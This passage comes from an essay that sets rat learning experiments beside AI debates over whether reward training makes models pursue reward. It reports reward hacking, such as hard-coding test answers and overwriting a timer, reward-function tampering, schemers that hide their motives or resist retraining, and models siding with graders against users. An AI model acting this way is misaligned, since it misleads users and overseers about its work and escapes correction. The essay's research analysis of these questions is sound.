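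This is strong evidence for a teaching signal that depends on an animal's actions rather than its rewards. It is less certain that the signal builds habits in Dickinson's sense, because the reported experiments tested the response to reward size but not whether the choices persisted after outcome devaluation. The researchers also excluded eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, reasoning that the probes had probably missed the tail. The exclusion is reasonable, since dopamine just in front of the tail does respond to reward, but it makes the absence of reward responses in the remaining mice slightly weaker evidence. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, perhaps through a separate group of cells.

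Dopamine may also help build knowledge of outcomes. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) recorded dopamine release in rats as they learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to reward. Release in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues. The rats were learning without reward, which Tolman would have recognised as latent learning. A dopamine signal during learning therefore does not prove that the animal is storing values or strengthening responses.

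### Habits as sequences

Balleine and Dezfouli doubt that habits and goal-directed actions compete. In their hierarchical account, practice joins movements into a sequence, such as pressing the lever and going straight to the tray. A goal-directed process determines whether the animal starts the sequence, but the animal does not evaluate each step once the sequence is running. A press in the middle of a sequence can therefore look insensitive to its outcome.

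Sean Ostlund and colleagues found some support for this by examining what rats did after each press. Devaluing the food reduced presses that were not followed by a visit to the tray more than it reduced those that were.

More evidence comes from a task in which people make two choices on each trial. They first choose between A and B, each of which usually leads to its own slot machine but occasionally to the other one, and then pick one of that machine's two arms. Suppose someone chooses A, happens to reach the machine that B usually leads to, and wins. A model-free learner raises the value of A and chooses it again, whereas a model-based learner switches to B, which is more likely to lead back to that machine. People's first choices show a mixture of the two patterns, which many researchers have taken as evidence of two competing controllers.

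Balleine and Dezfouli also looked at the second choice. After a win, people who repeated their first choice also tended to repeat their second, even if they had now arrived at the other machine. They made the second choice in less than 379 milliseconds when they repeated it, compared with more than 437 when they broke the sequence. Standard mixtures of model-free and model-based learning could reproduce the first choices but not the first and second choices together. Rats showed a similar pattern in a version with levers, once they had learned that the task had two stages.

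The account is less convincing for a simple lever press. If a rat starts the sequence of pressing and going to the tray because it leads to food, devaluing the food should make the rat less likely to start. Balleine and Dezfouli answer that the sequence may also include leaving the tray and returning to the lever, so the food arrives in the middle and the rat does not evaluate it. This could be right, but unless an experimenter knows where the sequence begins and ends before the devaluation test, the account can fit either result.

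The brain regions do not correspond neatly to the two forms of control either. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that these two regions have opposite effects on how rats learn a sequence of actions, but that damage to the prelimbic or infralimbic cortex makes no difference.

### Telling the accounts apart

In all these theories, a rat can be goal-directed at one time and habitual at another, but the theories differ on what it means for two systems to coexist.

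| Account | What coexists | A test that could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached and calculated values | Two estimates of the same value, one of which controls each choice | Habits that grow with repetition when reward is held constant |
| Successor representation | Stored predictions of future situations, alongside cached values or full calculation | Immediate adjustment when the links between situations change |
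| Value-free habits | A learner that follows reward and another that copies its choices | Habits that follow the size of reward when repetition is held constant |
| Action sequences | One goal-directed process that can choose single actions or whole sequences | Habitual single steps that are not part of any sequence |

Repetition and value are hard to separate because animals normally repeat whatever brings the most reward. An experimenter could separate them by using signals to make a rat press one lever 400 times for a small reward and a second lever 100 times for a large one. The rat should form a stronger habit of pressing the second lever if habits are cached values, but the first if habits come from repetition.

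Rats that keep receiving a devalued food provide some evidence about whether a habit is a cached value or a stimulus-response connection. Even after long training, normal rats soon stop pressing a lever when it delivers food that now disgusts them. Balleine and Dezfouli report that rats with damage to the goal-directed circuit are more likely to keep pressing, although they will not eat the food. If the remaining habit depended on a cached value, that value should fall with every worthless pellet, even without the goal-directed circuit. The rats' persistence is easier to explain if the habit is a stimulus-response connection, although a cached value that changes very slowly could also produce it.

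## Does reward training make an AI pursue reward? The positions

Hull and Tolman had to infer how reward changes a rat from what the rat did next. Developers who train an AI system by reward write the rule for the change themselves, so nobody disputes how the rule works. The dispute is over what the trained system has learned, and whether it will pursue reward itself when it can get reward without doing the task.

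### The policy-gradient update

These systems are neural networks. A large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines a network's policy, which is its mapping from situations to actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Reward is a number that a separate program calculates, for instance from how many tests the model's code passes.

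Policy-gradient methods use that number to adjust the weights. The computer scientist Ronald Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule:

change in weight = α × (r − b) × eligibility

Here α sets the speed of learning, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward so far. The eligibility is how fast the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes as the weight increases. The update therefore makes an action more likely in that situation if its reward was above the baseline, and less likely if it was below.

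Suppose a tiny network receives a tone as its input and goes left or right. It has one weight, w, and goes left with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

The eligibility is then 1 − p after a left turn and −p after a right turn. In the table, left earns a reward of 1 and right earns 0. The weight starts at 0, α is 2, and b stays at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Trial | Chance of left before | Choice | Reward | Change in w | Chance of left afterwards |
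|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Right | 0 | +0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | Left | 1 | +0.38 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.71 | Left | 1 | +0.29 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.76 | Right | 0 | +0.76 | 0.87 |

The third trial changes the weight less than the second, even though the reward is the same, because left was already more likely. Hull's learning curve flattens in a similar way. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh show that with more than two actions, an above-average reward raises the preference for the chosen action and lowers the preference for each other action in proportion to its probability.

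The network's only input is the tone. The training program uses the reward to scale the change in the weight, but the network never receives the reward. If the developer stops the training and starts rewarding right turns, the network will usually still go left. If the network had a second input for a click, a trial with only the tone would leave the click's weight unchanged, because the rule also multiplies each weight's change by the activity of its input. This rule is very close to Thorndike's law of effect, in which the reward is not part of what the animal learns. It is a little further from Hull's theory, in which habits never weaken.

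Williams proved that, on average, these changes move the weights in a direction that increases the expected reward. This result is about the training, and the trained network may do no more than turn left at a tone. But in a large network, the rule can strengthen whatever internal processing made the rewarded action more likely, including predictions of what an action will lead to. A law of effect can therefore produce a policy that acts on expectancies, much as Hull hoped to derive anticipation from reinforcement.

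In a longer task, such as repairing a program, the reward may come only at the end. Williams's rule for such episodes adds up the eligibilities of all the steps and multiplies the total by the final reward. The rule therefore strengthens the useless steps in a successful attempt along with the useful ones, and can separate them only over further attempts.

### Turner's case

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that many experts know that training increases reward and wrongly conclude that the trained agent must want it. He called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He expected policy-gradient training to produce agents that mainly pursue other aims, though perhaps with a weaker interest in reward.

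In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments the robot's processing is mostly about recognising trash and getting it into the can, so reward strengthens that processing. Later the robot learns that pressing the button causes these changes. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, since thinking about pressing it has never led to reward. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button, and less trash would end up in the can.

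Reward-seeking could still arise, depending on what the learner is thinking when the reward comes. If someone thinks about friends and the way to the shop before eating pizza, they will have those thoughts more often. But if they go for pizza because it will be rewarding, eating it strengthens that motive, and they will act for the sake of reward more often.

In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. He also imagines an agent that gets reward only by reaching a goal, which is the only red object around. Training then selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. The dual-solution plus-maze had the same ambiguity, since a rat could find the food by going to a particular place or by making a particular turn. Turner's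 argument shows that we can't infer an agent's motive from a high score in training, but it leaves open whether some motives are more likely than others.

Mathematicians have proved that some reward-learning algorithms will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that such proofs don't apply to realistic agents, which would soon destroy themselves if they tried every action. If the proofs did apply, he writes, a learning algorithm could force a person to cross the world to take cocaine.

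The button argument explains why a robot that already cares about trash would protect that aim, but not why it would come to care about trash rather than, say, the trainer's approval. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might seize the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. Under Turner's test, that would not be reward-seeking, but it could be just as dangerous.

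### Shards

*Shard Theory* (2022) develops the same idea into an account of how both people and trained networks acquire values. A shard is a computation that steers behaviour when certain situations activate it. In the theory's example, a baby happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue, and the sugar triggers reinforcement of whatever processing was active just before. The next time the baby sees a bright red disc like the lollipop, it is more likely to reach for it. If crying has brought a lollipop within reach, reinforcement also strengthens the computation that led to crying, and the two computations form a chain.

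A small shard is hard to tell from a stimulus-response connection. But the theory also holds that shards can grow into planners that have detailed models of the world and bargain with one another over what the person does. For example, someone might turn down a place at a prestigious law school because she foresees that it would strengthen her selfish side. The theory gives the same kind of explanation for why most people avoid heroin even though they know how rewarding it would be. But heroin may also be a poor way to get reward in the long run, which weakens this example as evidence.

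Shard theory therefore combines something like Hull's habits and Tolman's expectancies in one learner, as Dickinson did for rats. The theory did not yet specify which shards would form under a given pattern of rewards, or which would become planners. *Shard Theory* also acknowledges that it has no good explanation of why people get better with age at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, and it rates the theory's chances of success as low.

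### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

By 2025 language models often cheated on their tasks, for instance by writing code that contained the expected test answers instead of computing them. Developers call this reward hacking, and people asked Turner whether it refuted his 2022 essay. He replied in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, an AI finds an unintended way to produce work that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum. The essay was about reward optimisation, and nearly all the observed cheating was specification gaming.

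He still holds that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues, that realistic reward functions do not represent goals, and that reward training will not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal. As evidence for the last claim, he cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step to alter its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledges that this tests only tampering. A model could choose its actions because they bring reward without ever altering the reward function, and even a model that writes about wanting higher reward may only mean that it wants to do well.

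Turner withdrew his argument that reward-seeking could become an agent's main motive only if it developed early in training, when the agent would not yet know about reward. This may be true of people, who come to care about their friends long before they hear of the brain's reward system. But a language model first learns to predict text, some of it about AI and reward, so it already has thoughts about reward that reward training can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and that it would probably be easy to deliberately train one to do so.

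He still predicts that ordinary reward training will not produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if published work described a trained system that met three conditions:

- It chooses more reward without the completed task over the completed task without more reward more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks.
- Nobody told it to maximise reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
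- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

A second prediction is that such behaviour depends on text about AI in the model's training data. Researchers could refute this, for example, by reproducing the behaviour in a model trained without such text.

Under the condition about influencing the signal, Turner's prediction would survive even if a model always worked out what its grader favours and supplied it against the user's wishes, as long as the model did not tamper or deceive. That intermediate motive may be the more common one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that versions of an OpenAI model increasingly sided with the grader as reward training went on.

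A reply to Turner's essay makes a similar point about o3, another OpenAI model, which seems to aim to "solve the task", but with an idea of the task that is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Another reply suggests asking which step a motive targets in the causal chain from events in the world to the reward signal. In one of its examples, an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster overwrote the timer to show zero. The reply treats the timer as an input to the reward function, much like a camera, so on this view even that AI was not acting on the reward signal directly.

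### Which motives would training strengthen?

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from much the same view as Turner, that training strengthens the computations that lead to reward. They ask which computations it would strengthen most. In their model, a motive is fit if acting on it during training gives it influence over the AI's behaviour after release.

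Suppose a model must write a program that passes ten tests, but one test is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. The reward is the number of tests passed.

| Motive | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Write a program that does what the user wants | 9 |
| Pass whatever tests there are | 10 |
| Get reward | 10 |
| Make as many paperclips as possible in the distant future, and do well in training to get the chance | 10 |

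The motive the developers intended earns the least reward. The other three earn the same amount and illustrate the three kinds of motive that Mallen and Shlegeris consider fittest. Wanting to pass tests could be part of a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together earn full reward. An AI that wants reward is a fitness-seeker, meaning it pursues its own influence or a close cause of that influence. An AI that wants paperclips is a schemer, meaning it seeks influence as a means to something else.

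All three kinds do equally well in training, so we need other grounds for deciding between them. The main argument for reward-seeking is that it works on every kind of task. A model may have no special habits for a new kind of task but still be able to work out what will earn reward. Pursuing reward then earns reward immediately and is strengthened, and training on many different tasks can strengthen it in all of them, whereas a trick for passing spreadsheet tests is strengthened only by spreadsheet tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with the way language models learn general patterns instead of memorising each text. One general motive may also take fewer weights to represent than many special ones.

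This is a good answer to Turner's example of the red object. Approaching red things works only while the goal is red, but reward is common to every task. Turner noticed in 2022 that varied training might favour thinking about reward for this reason. But following instructions is general too, and it earns less reward than reward-seeking only where the reward is flawed. Developers can fix the reward, or change the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour counts as following them.

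The policy-gradient rule also limits the argument. Suppose that, on a certain task, answers based on thinking about reward earn 0.8 on average and other answers earn 0.6. If the model seldom thinks about reward, the baseline is about 0.6, so answers based on thinking about reward earn 0.2 more than the baseline and become more common. If the model also learns skills specific to the task that earn 0.8, the advantage disappears and reward-seeking stops growing. Reward-seeking should therefore grow most when the tasks are so varied that the model gets little practice at any one of them.

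Other considerations favour kludges. Special habits are faster than reasoning about reward, and if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, one motive for each may be enough. Current models also finish training without trying some tricks that would have got them more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore treat a motive's fitness like evidence in a statistical inference, to be combined with how likely that motive was at the outset. They do not predict which kind of motive will result. They also concede that their model will be little use if early accidents matter a lot, as when an AI gives up a trick after a few penalties and never discovers a subtler version that would have been rewarded.

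### Reward and its neighbours

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should take several similar motives just as seriously. One AI might want reward on the whole current episode, such as one attempt at repairing a program. Another might care only about the return on its present action, which is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is again the discount on later rewards. When training gives a single reward at the end of the attempt, the two motives lead to the same behaviour. They can separate if rewards arrive along the way.

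A third AI might want to remain in use and be willing to give up reward for that. To distinguish it from an AI that wants reward, developers could try what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the AI high reward for misbehaving in an isolated setting. An AI that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it, while one that wants to stay in use should refuse. A refusal therefore does not show that an AI has the motives its developers intended. The AI may also have refused because it did not believe the offer. If developers train away the reward-seeking they can detect, they may be left with an AI that wants influence and hides it.

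### Agents that plan for reward

Turner limited his 2022 argument to model-free policy-gradient training. An agent that plans with a model of the world can be built to pursue reward when it chooses actions. For example, AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is rewarded for winning during training, and it searches ahead for moves that are likely to win.

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, makes a broader case about a future AI that would learn in the way he thinks brains do. One learning process would improve its model of the world, and another would keep adjusting its desires to match the reward function more closely. Eventually the desires would match the function's mistakes as well. If human approval counted as reward, the AI might discover that it could secure approval by kidnapping people's families. Byrnes thinks this pull is strong but not irresistible.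 He has avoided cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, and an AI that understood its own training could likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. (He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it ignores what the AI is thinking, which has nothing to do with Hull's theory of learning.)

A model-free training rule can also produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose the left-or-right network receives its recent choices and rewards as input and can combine them. If the developer keeps changing which side earns reward during training, the network can learn to switch sides after a few failures. It will keep doing this after its weights stop changing. The update rule is the same as before, but reward is now an input to the policy. Language models that can read test results and comments on their work are more like this network than like the one that receives only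 a tone.

### Three claims about reward

The AI debate involves three claims. The weakest is that reward changes the policy, which is true of any system trained with reward. Another is that the trained policy represents outcomes and chooses actions for what they lead to, as Tolman thought rats did. The strongest is that reward itself is among the outcomes the policy pursues.

An agent could have all the features Tolman described and still not care about reward. A trash-collecting robot might know where the can is, take a new route when the usual corridor is blocked, and stop if the can catches fire. It might also expect the trainer to press the reward button each time, as a rat in a maze expects a white wall around the next corner, but the button press need not be its reason for collecting trash.

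| What the robot has learned | If the can has moved | If nobody is guarding the button |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus-response connections | It takes the trash to the old spot | It ignores the button |
| To get trash into the can | It finds the new spot | It leaves the button alone, or protects it |
| To get reward | It finds the new spot if that is the easiest way to get reward | It presses the button |

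The rat experiments could not easily separate the last two rows, because sucrose was both the outcome of pressing the lever and the event that reinforced it. If a rat stops pressing once sucrose has made it ill, it was working for sucrose, but this doesn't show that it cared about reinforcement as such. In AI training, the outcome, trash in the can, is separate from the number that scales the update, so an agent can pursue one without the other.

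Turner, Mallen and Shlegeris do not present their disagreement as a continuation of the Tolman–Hull dispute. Turner borrows the behaviourists' term "reinforcement schedule", but he draws his comparisons from evolution, addiction and everyday human motives. Reinforcement learning does have a historical link to the psychology of learning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts the Rescorla–Wagner model of classical conditioning, published in 1972, among the earliest reinforcement-learning models. In that model, learning depends on the difference between predicted and obtained outcomes.

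Turner agrees with Thorndike about what reward does during training, but his robot leaves the button alone because it foresees what pressing it would lead to, which requires an expectancy. Some of the kludges that Mallen and Shlegeris describe are fixed responses to particular situations, like Hull's habits, while their fitness-seekers and schemers act on beliefs about consequences. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" only to predict what an AI will do, and make no claim about the mechanism inside it. Kendler thought "cognitive map" and "S-R connection" should be read the same way.

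Reward hacking alone is not good evidence for the strongest claim, that reward training makes a model pursue reward. If a model has often earned reward by copying expected answers from test files into its code, a test file may come to trigger the copying even if the model doesn't anticipate reward or any other outcome.

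## Latent-learning and revaluation tests on trained agents

Outcome devaluation could help distinguish such copying from the pursuit of an outcome, as it did for lever presses in rats. But a rat learns a food's new value by eating it, while a trained agent may have no way to learn that anything has changed.

### Devaluing a diamond

Suppose an agent starts at the junction of a small gridworld. A diamond worth 1 is three moves to the left, and a ring worth 0.6 is three moves to the right. Each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, so the first step left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 and the first step right is worth 0.49. A well-trained agent therefore goes left. The developer then freezes the weights and makes the diamond worthless.

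| Agent | What the developer changes | Choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that sees only the maze | The reward function | Left |
| Stored action values | The reward function | Left |
| Planner with a separate reward model | The diamond's value in that model | Right |
| Policy that also receives the name of its goal | The name, from "diamond" to "ring" | Right, if it has learned to use the name |

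In the top row, the same picture passes through the same weights, so the agent's chance of going left cannot change. This does not show that the agent has a habit, because a network that predicted what each arm led to would also go left, just as a rat that had not yet become ill would keep pressing for sucrose.

Stored action values also stay unchanged, but the planner recalculates the values as 0 on the left and 0.49 on the right. But in this case the developer edited the planner's model, so the agent has not learned the diamond's new value for itself.

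An agent that receives the name of its goal is an intermediate case. It may know where the ring is, or it may have learned a separate response to each combination of name and maze. The developer can test which is true by naming an object that has never been the goal in that maze. Researchers have long used meta-learning to train networks with memory to learn new tasks within an episode. Such a network could adapt to a change with frozen weights, but only if its inputs contained information about the change.

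To copy the rat experiment more closely, the developer could teach the agent the diamond's new value by resuming training in a separate room where reaching a diamond brings a penalty. But this would directly weaken the agent's tendency to walk up to diamonds, so an S-R theorist could explain the result. The developer could avoid that by placing the agent on the diamond. Williams's rule would then leave the policy unchanged, because the agent has chosen no action for the rule to strengthen or weaken. Only an agent that also learns in some other way, such as by updating a model of the world, could pass this test.

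The agent should then return to the maze with its weights frozen and no reward among its inputs, as in an extinction test. Neither object should be visible from the junction, or the agent could avoid the diamond on sight. The ring keeps its value and provides a comparison. Because any further training can disturb a network, a second agent should serve as a control by receiving the same penalties for an object that is not in the maze. The developer also needs to check separately that the first agent now avoids diamonds, and to repeat the experiment with agents trained from different random starting weights.

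### Goals that outlast their training

Papers from 2022 and 2023 described goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use the order of agents' training to predict which goals they would pursue.

Brown and Young's agents saw pictures of small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on another object, which gave 96 more. They tested each of the 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24 that included a new colour and two new shapes. Each agent ran 100 mazes per pair.

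The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in their training required it. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

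Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less value than usual.

Brown and Young explain this with a model partly inspired by the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a limit. In this simplified version, the limit is 4 and the values of colour and shape rise equally fast.

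| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue diamonds, then red crosses | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, red already has a value of 2 when training on crosses begins. Red and cross share the 2 points that remain before the limit. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

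In the full model, agents can learn different features at different speeds, and the features can affect one another. With 57 fitted parameters, it predicted the favourite in 88 per cent of the clear cases across 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77 per cent, and one that left out the order of the stages was right in 87 per cent, so the order mattered much less than which goals the agent had been trained on.

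This persistence resembles a habit that continues after its reward is gone, but the experiment did not test devaluation, because blue diamonds were absent from the second stage and the agents never found one worthless. The agents' consistent preferences also do not show that they expected anything from reaching an object, since each object might simply attract them with a certain strength. Because the agents could reach their goals in new mazes, they cannot have been repeating a fixed series of turns, but they might have learned to approach a shape. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network, already known to favour shape over colour in other tasks.

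### Objects that were never the goal

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) asked in *Latent learning* whether networks learn things during one task that they can use in another. They argue that networks often fail to do so through changes to their weights, which they call parametric learning.

In one test, a language model learned 4,096 codebooks, each of which matched 40 input symbols to output symbols. The model saw every codebook's full definition and practised encoding messages, but for some codebooks the practice messages left out certain symbols. The model could later recite the definitions, and it could encode the missing symbols when the definition was in its context. Without the definition there, it almost always failed.

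Another experiment tested whether a model could reverse facts, such as by answering "Who taught Aristotle?" after learning that Plato taught Aristotle. The model learned 20,000 facts in one direction and all but 200 of them in reverse as well. It did almost no better on those 200 reversals than if it had never seen the facts.

The gridworld test was closer to Tolman's experiments. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agent could see only a small area around itself. Fifteen were goals during training, while the agent merely passed the other five many times. One group of agents learned from reward in 3,072 mazes, and another learned to imitate the best routes in 100 mazes. Both groups were much worse at finding the five objects when these became goals. The reward-trained agents had also learned to reconstruct what they saw, so they had not simply ignored the objects.

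The researchers then gave the networks records of relevant past episodes. With these, the networks nearly solved the codebook and reversal tests. They also did better in the gridworld, although they still found the five objects much less often than the objects they had been trained to find. Irrelevant records did not help with reversals. The networks also needed practice at using information within an episode. Without it, a model given the relevant records scored only about 12 per cent on reversals and 6 per cent on codebooks.

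Lampinen and colleagues compare the retrieved records to episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Their results show that a network can use an old experience in a new way once it has the record. However, the researchers chose the records, so the network did not have to find the right one. Networks can also answer correctly without records when associations suggest the answer. For example, on a set of facts about categories, even the ordinary model did fairly well on reversals if similar things had similar properties.

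Lampinen and colleagues describe latent learning as a gap between natural and artificial intelligence. Their gridworld results support this less than they seem to, because the agents passed the five objects while looking for something else, and rats did not reliably show latent learning under that condition either. A fairer comparison would give the agents a period without any goal, as rats have when they explore an empty maze.

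### Delaying the reward

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the delayed food reward used in Blodgett's and Tolman's experiments. They trained some language models with reward throughout and others without reward at first. The table shows average scores on six sets of mathematics problems.

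| Model | Before training | After unrewarded phase only | Reward throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without reward, and every model that received reward late finished slightly ahead of its counterpart. Xiong and colleagues conclude that language models show the latent learning Tolman found in rats.

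The word "unrewarded" is misleading here. In the rewarded training, a model writes four answers to each mathematics question, and the program compares each answer's reward with the average for the four. If all four earn the same reward, the reward has no effect on the weights. But in the unrewarded phase, the program treated every answer as equally far above average, so it strengthened whatever the model wrote. This is closer to Guthrie's theory, which did not require reward, than to a rat exploring a maze without food.

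Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that such training should not make a model worse. The proof assumes that answers tend to be more useful when the model favours them more than an earlier reference version did. If so, strengthening those answers helps, but this assumes most of what the proof is meant to show.

The models had also learned a great deal of mathematics before the experiment, and some of the gains may come from using it more consistently. Llama 8B's score on a set of school problems rose from 23 per cent to 64 per cent after the unrewarded phase. The smaller Llama 3B scored 46 per cent on the same problems. The larger model probably knew at least as much arithmetic, so part of its gain may have come from giving answers in a form the scoring program could recognise.

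The rats' most striking result was their sudden improvement after finding food. Xiong and colleagues mainly compare the best scores each model reached, which do not show how quickly the late-rewarded models caught up. They list 500 steps for each kind of mathematics training, so the models with two phases may have trained for longer. The experiment shows that a model can improve without being told which answers are right, but not that it learned about its surroundings and used that knowledge once it was rewarded.

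### Old actions under new instructions

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in words, so experimenters can change only the goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in simulated homes, science laboratories and a shopping website.

The researchers first replaced the task with "xxxx" partway through an episode and let the model ask what it should do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted without asking in 81 per cent of its responses in the homes, 37 per cent in the laboratories and 95 per cent in the shop. In the homes, it acted almost every time when recent events suggested a next step, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it, but only 29 per cent of the time when a choice remained open.

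This could be a response triggered by context or a sensible guess. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, bought a grey curtain on the basis of a risky inference rather than out of habit. It noted that it had no stated goal and reasoned that it would not have selected a grey curtain unless the user wanted grey.

Replacing the task with a different one is a better test. Liu and colleagues built 458 cases in which the action recorded under the old task was wrong for the new one. They measured how often models took the old action, both before and after training on the original kinds of task. Most of the training used demonstrations, but one model was also trained with reward.

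| Model and training | Setting | Old action before training | Old action after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, demonstrations | Homes | 2.6% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, demonstrations | Homes | 0.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, demonstrations | Shop | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward | Homes | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward | Shop | 10.0% | 34.8% |

The problem remained when the demonstrations began by restating the task. In one case, a model holding a phone beside a drawer correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but it then put the phone in the drawer.

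This behavior is like a habit because the situation seems to produce the old action even though it no longer serves the goal, and the behavior usually becomes more common with training. The restated task makes it unlikely that the model simply failed to read the new instruction. But the model may not have known how to carry it out, and training on a narrow set of tasks may have made it worse at following instructions in general. An untrained model might also score low because it seldom chooses the recorded action under any task. Comparing a model's choices under the old and new tasks would help separate these explanations.

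Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by including contrasts between tasks in the training. Their method penalises a model if a recorded response depends less on the task that called for it than it did at the start. Qwen3-8B then repeated old actions less often, and its average success on new kinds of task rose from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. Contrasts with similar tasks worked better than contrasts with random ones. Rats likewise stayed goal-directed for longer when they had two levers that earned different foods, although the mechanism may differ.

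### Preferences that do not affect effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) varied what success would lead to while keeping the task, and therefore what the model had to do, the same.

Seven language models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from different countries or adopting different policies. Their choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94 per cent of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They were told that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. For each comparison, a model wrote one piece for an outcome it had ranked high and another for one it had ranked low. Three other language models judged the pieces without knowing which was which.

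| Comparison | How often the judges chose the piece named first |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it was "world-class" against told it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, a preferred outcome made no reliable difference to how well the models wrote. Larger differences in preference did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Urging the models to do well did improve their work, so they were able to write better.

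The models' effort, like a rat's habit, did not depend on what success would bring. In Hull's terms, the preferred outcome did not raise K (incentive motivation). But the models had never learned from experience that better essays produced these outcomes. They had only read it in the instructions, and may not have believed it. They may also have been trained to write well whatever the purpose, or their answers when asked to choose between outcomes may be poor evidence of what they would work for.

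The harmful outcomes did make the writing worse, so what the models read about consequences could affect their work. They may have held back because they foresaw harm, or the harmful words may have triggered a reluctance learned in safety training. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available. They cite another study in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed effects on how well they worked. A stronger test would first establish that the models believed the sponsor's promise.

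## Changing what a language model believes is rewarded

Researchers can give a model a belief, instead of just telling it something, by training it on documents that treat the claim as true. In July 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study that used this method to test whether models act on what they think their grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work.

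### Two motives, one behaviour

Suppose a user asks for a program and the grader rewards programs that work. A model that wants to help the user and a model that wants the grader's approval will both write a working program. Both earn full reward, so training can't distinguish them.

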